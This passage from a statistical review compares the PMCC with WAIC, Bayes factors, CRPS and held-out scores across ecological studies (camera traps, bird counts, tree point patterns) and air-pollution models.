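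The number of predictors selected depends heavily on the tolerance and the required probability of staying within it. One data set has 60 predictors of whether a sonar signal comes from a particular kind of object. With a tolerance of 0.01 per observation, requiring near certainty selects about 35 predictors, while accepting a small probability selects only three. If the predictors cost nothing, Piironen and Vehtari would keep them all.

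This design cannot show how the PMCC performs when an analyst compares a few models chosen in advance. Luck matters much less in that case, and the paper says that overfitting may be negligible. The experiment also cannot show the harm from using an improper score, because every regression assumed normal errors with constant variance.

### Camera traps

Dey, Delampady and Gopalaswamy, in *Bayesian model selection for spatial capture–recapture models*, tested model choice criteria on models that ecologists use to count animals. They simulated surveys of 100 animals, 40 of them male, over 50 occasions. Each survey had 160 stations, each with two cameras facing each other. They simulated ten data sets for each of twelve scenarios, which differed in how far the animals roam, how often they pass a station and how reliably the cameras record them.

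The true model treats an animal's passing a station and a camera's recording it as separate events, and it lets males and females roam over different distances. Three rival models lack one or both of these features.

| Model | Separates passing and recording | Distances differ by sex |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (true) | yes | yes |
| M2 | no | yes |
| M3 | yes | no |
| M4 | no | no |

The PMCC favored M1 and M2. It selected the true model nearly a third of the time in the three least informative scenarios but failed to select it when the data were moderately or highly informative. Dey and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for finding the true model in uninformative data, because the alternatives did worse there. The support for this recommendation is weak, because those scenarios contain only 30 data sets and picking one of the four models at random would be right a quarter of the time.

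The pattern of choices probably arises because the criterion adds up observations one at a time. In M1 and M2, the probability that a given camera records a given animal has the same form, but the models differ in how often both cameras record the animal together. Suppose an animal passes the nearest station on 5% of occasions and each camera then records it 90% of the time. Each camera records it on 4.5% of occasions, and both do so on 4.05%. With the same 4.5% for each camera, M2 would predict that both record it on only 0.2% of occasions, because it treats the cameras as independent. Double photographs should therefore distinguish the models easily, but a sum over single observations doesn't include how often they occur. A difference between the sexes changes the single probabilities, so the criterion can detect it.

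Bayes factors did better when the data were informative. The version Dey and colleagues prefer selected the true model more than 80% of the time in seven of the twelve scenarios, and usually selected M3 or M4 in the other five. The harmonic mean estimate, an easily computed version that many statisticians distrust, also selected the true model in most scenarios. WAIC and DIC usually selected M3, although one version of WAIC selected the true model more often as the data became more informative.

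With only ten data sets per scenario, the percentages are rough. If a criterion is right in half of ten data sets, the standard error of that share is 16 percentage points. More data sets would have taken a lot of computing, since fitting all four models to one data set takes about eight days. The study also measured how well the selected models estimated the number of animals, but not how well they forecast new surveys.

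### Bird counts

In *Comparison of WAIC and posterior predictive approaches for N-mixture models*, Gaya and Ketz simulated repeated bird counts at 15, 25 or 50 sites. The number of birds at a site follows a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on forest cover. On each of four visits, an observer detects each bird with a probability that depends on the wind. The four candidate models include both effects, only one, or neither. Some simulations cover one season, and others cover five years with a weak or strong trend in the number of birds.

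The paper compares the PMCC with WAIC and with a modified WAIC that also includes the probability of the unobserved number of birds at each site. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each criterion selected the true model, averaged over the three numbers of sites. Each row covers 300 data sets.

| Simulation | Average detection | PMCC | WAIC | Modified WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
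| Single season | low | 18% | 65% | 68% |
| Single season | high | 3% | 54% | 80% |
| Weak trend | low | 12% | 88% | 92% |
| Weak trend | high | 1% | 45% | 92% |
| Strong trend | low | 51% | 98% | 93% |
| Strong trend | high | 42% | 94% | 99% |

Choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, so the PMCC did worse than chance in four of the six rows. More sites did not reliably improve its accuracy. In the single-season simulations with low detection, it was right 19%, 24% and 11% of the time with 15, 25 and 50 sites, respectively.

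The replicates behind these scores are conditional, meaning that they keep the estimated number of birds at each site. If observers detect nearly every bird, the counts give that number almost exactly, so forest cover barely affects the replicates even though it determines where the birds live. This explains why the criterion does not show whether forest cover matters, but not why its success rate is 1% to 3%, which implies that it systematically favors wrong models.

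The code may have followed the paper's misprinted formula for the fit term. If so, the simulations tested something other than the PMCC.

Gaya and Ketz also fitted 16 models to counts of three species from 180 checklists at 48 locations in southern California. The checklists come from eBird, a database of sightings by volunteers. For each species, the table lists the best model's predictors of abundance and, after the semicolon, its predictors of detection. The number in brackets is the weight the criterion gives that model among the 16.

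| Species | PMCC | WAIC | Modified WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bewick's wren | elevation; duration, observers, forest (0.19) | elevation, forest, water; all four (0.27) | elevation, forest; all four (0.96) |
| Mourning dove | elevation, forest; all four (0.24) | elevation, forest; duration, observers, forest (0.24) | elevation, forest, water; duration, observers, forest (1.00) |
| House finch | elevation; duration, observers, forest (0.72) | elevation, forest, water; all four (1.00) | elevation, forest, water; all four (1.00) |

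For every species, the PMCC selects a different model from the two versions of WAIC. This hardly affects the estimated number of birds for the wren and the dove, but for the house finch, the PMCC's model implies substantially fewer birds than the model both versions of WAIC selected. The true numbers are unknown, and the paper does not test the models on held-out checklists, so the comparison does not show which model predicts better.

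### Point patterns

Gelfand, who co-developed D_k, later compared models with other measures. Leininger and Gelfand (2017), in *Bayesian Inference and Model Assessment for Spatial Point Patterns*, consider data that consist of locations, such as those of trees in a forest. They place squares at random over the region and compare the observed number of points in each square with the model's predictions. They compute squared error (divided by the expected count), the coverage of prediction intervals, and the ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for counts. They recommend computing these on held-out data whenever possible.

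Holding out points requires some care because the number of points is random. Leininger and Gelfand assign each point independently to the training set with probability p, and otherwise to the test set. If the points occur independently given an underlying intensity surface, the two sets are independent given that surface. The predicted test intensity is then (1 − p)/p times the training intensity.

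One experiment compared two models of 530 sweetgum trees in Duke Forest, North Carolina. One model explains tree density by elevation alone, and the other adds a smooth random surface. The trees were split into training and test data three times, with p = 0.5. On the test data, the model with the surface had a ranked probability score 15% to 35% better for squares covering at least 5% of the region. Its squared error was 25% to 40% better for squares covering 0.5% to 2.5% of the region, and 5% to 10% better for other sizes. The in-sample scores also favored the model with the surface.

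In-sample coverage was less trustworthy. In a split with p = 0.5, the 90% prediction intervals of the model with the surface contained 98% of the training counts and 90% of the test counts. Those of the model with elevation alone contained 84% and 76%. The better model's intervals seem too wide when judged by the training data, although they are about right for new data.

This kind of splitting fails when points repel each other, because removing some of them changes the spacing of those that remain. Leininger and Gelfand therefore had to use in-sample scores to compare a Poisson process, whose points are independent, with a Strauss process, in which close pairs are rare. They simulated ten patterns from each process on a small and a large region. The in-sample ranked probability score selected the correct process only slightly more than half the time, even with many points. The two processes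 had similar average densities, so counts in squares did little to distinguish them.

Counting pairs of points close together worked far better. When the data came from the Strauss process on the small region, about 99% of the patterns simulated from the Poisson model had more pairs within a distance of 0.02 than the data did, compared with about 41% of those simulated from the fitted Strauss model.

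They found the same difficulty with 71 pine saplings in a 10-metre square in Sweden. The Strauss models in the table differ in the distance, in metres, within which the saplings repel each other. The first three rows are for squares covering 5% of the plot, and the last row gives the share of simulated patterns that had fewer pairs within 0.72 metres than the data.

| Measure | Poisson | Strauss 0.25 | Strauss 0.45 | Strauss 0.55 | Strauss 0.72 |
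|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked probability score | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Standardized squared error | 1.45 | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated patterns with fewer close pairs | 2% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 36% |

Squared error and the ranked probability score both rank the Strauss model with a distance of 0.72 first, and the pair counts support only that model. But squared error improves steadily as the distance grows, and the ranked probability score ranks the Poisson model second. So a proper score may not give a clear answer when it is computed on the fitted data and measures a feature that the models share.

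### Both kinds of measure in applied papers

Applied papers on air pollution and other spatial data often report the PMCC with other measures, but they compute it in different ways. *A Bayesian Multisource Fusion Model for Spatiotemporal PM2.5 in an Urban Setting* (2025) compares the fit of its models by the PMCC and the squared correlation between observed and fitted values. The squared correlation does not change if all the fitted values are too high by the same amount, so the PMCC adds useful information. The table shows the design of three analyses that also use held-out data.

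| Analysis | G + P computed on | Measures on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| *Additive Nonparametric Regression with Spatial and Network Objects* (2026) | the training data | squared error, and coverage and length of 95% intervals |
| Sahu (2025), in *bmstdr* | the fitted data, on the modeled scale | root mean squared error, absolute error, CRPS and coverage, on the original scale |
| *A joint bayesian space-time model to integrate spatially misaligned air pollution data* (2020) | six validation sets | log score, CRPS and root mean squared error |

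In the 2026 and 2025 designs, the PMCC differs from the held-out measures in both its formula and the data it uses. If they rank two models differently, an analyst cannot tell whether the variance term or the reuse of the data is the cause. *A joint bayesian space-time model to integrate spatially misaligned air pollution data* avoids this problem by computing every measure on the same validation sets, so any disagreement must come from the formulas. The PMCC is still an improper score on held-out data.

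The fitted values of that paper's model include uncertainty about the parameters but not measurement error, so comparing them directly with observations would make the predictive variances too small. The paper therefore converts the fitted values to the scale of the outcome and draws 100 values from a normal distribution at each site. With 100 draws, each estimated variance is typically off by about 14%, but these errors largely average out over many sites and times.

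*Additive Nonparametric Regression with Spatial and Network Objects* shows a practical limit of the PMCC. One competing method, labeled NN, gives predictions without variances, so P cannot be computed for it. The paper can compare NN with the Bayesian models by squared error on the 100 test samples, but not by PMCC.

*Pollution State Modeling for Mexico City* (2018) chooses its models entirely on held-out data. It removes 10% of the ozone and particulate measurements, taking out both pollutants at the same randomly chosen places and times so that one cannot help predict the other. Its preferred criterion is the CRPS because this score assesses the whole predictive distribution. Since the missing measurements are scattered at random, the test measures how well the models fill gaps in the record more than how well they forecast.

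Held-out scores from small spatial data sets are also noisy. Sahu fits five models to average ozone at 20 of the 28 New York sites and predicts the other eight. All the prediction intervals from all five models contain the observed values, and the models perform about equally. If these are 95% intervals and the sites are independent, a well-calibrated model would cover all eight observations about two times in three, so this result is little evidence about calibration. Even for a perfect normal forecast, the average CRPS over eight independent sites has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, though the difference between two models' averages usually varies less.

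When one of these models was tested with four-fold cross-validation, its 95% intervals covered only four of the seven held-out sites in one fold. If the sites were independent and the intervals accurate, coverage this low would occur less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the model's intervals are sometimes too narrow or that errors at different sites are related. The first split of the same data showed no such problem.

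Sahu concludes that if one of the five models must be chosen, the spatial model fitted with Stan is best by root mean squared error. In that model, the rate at which correlation declines with distance is fixed at 0.4, a value chosen by cross-validation on the same ozone data. The model's lead is therefore probably slightly too large, for the same reason that the scores in Piironen and Vehtari's searches were too good.
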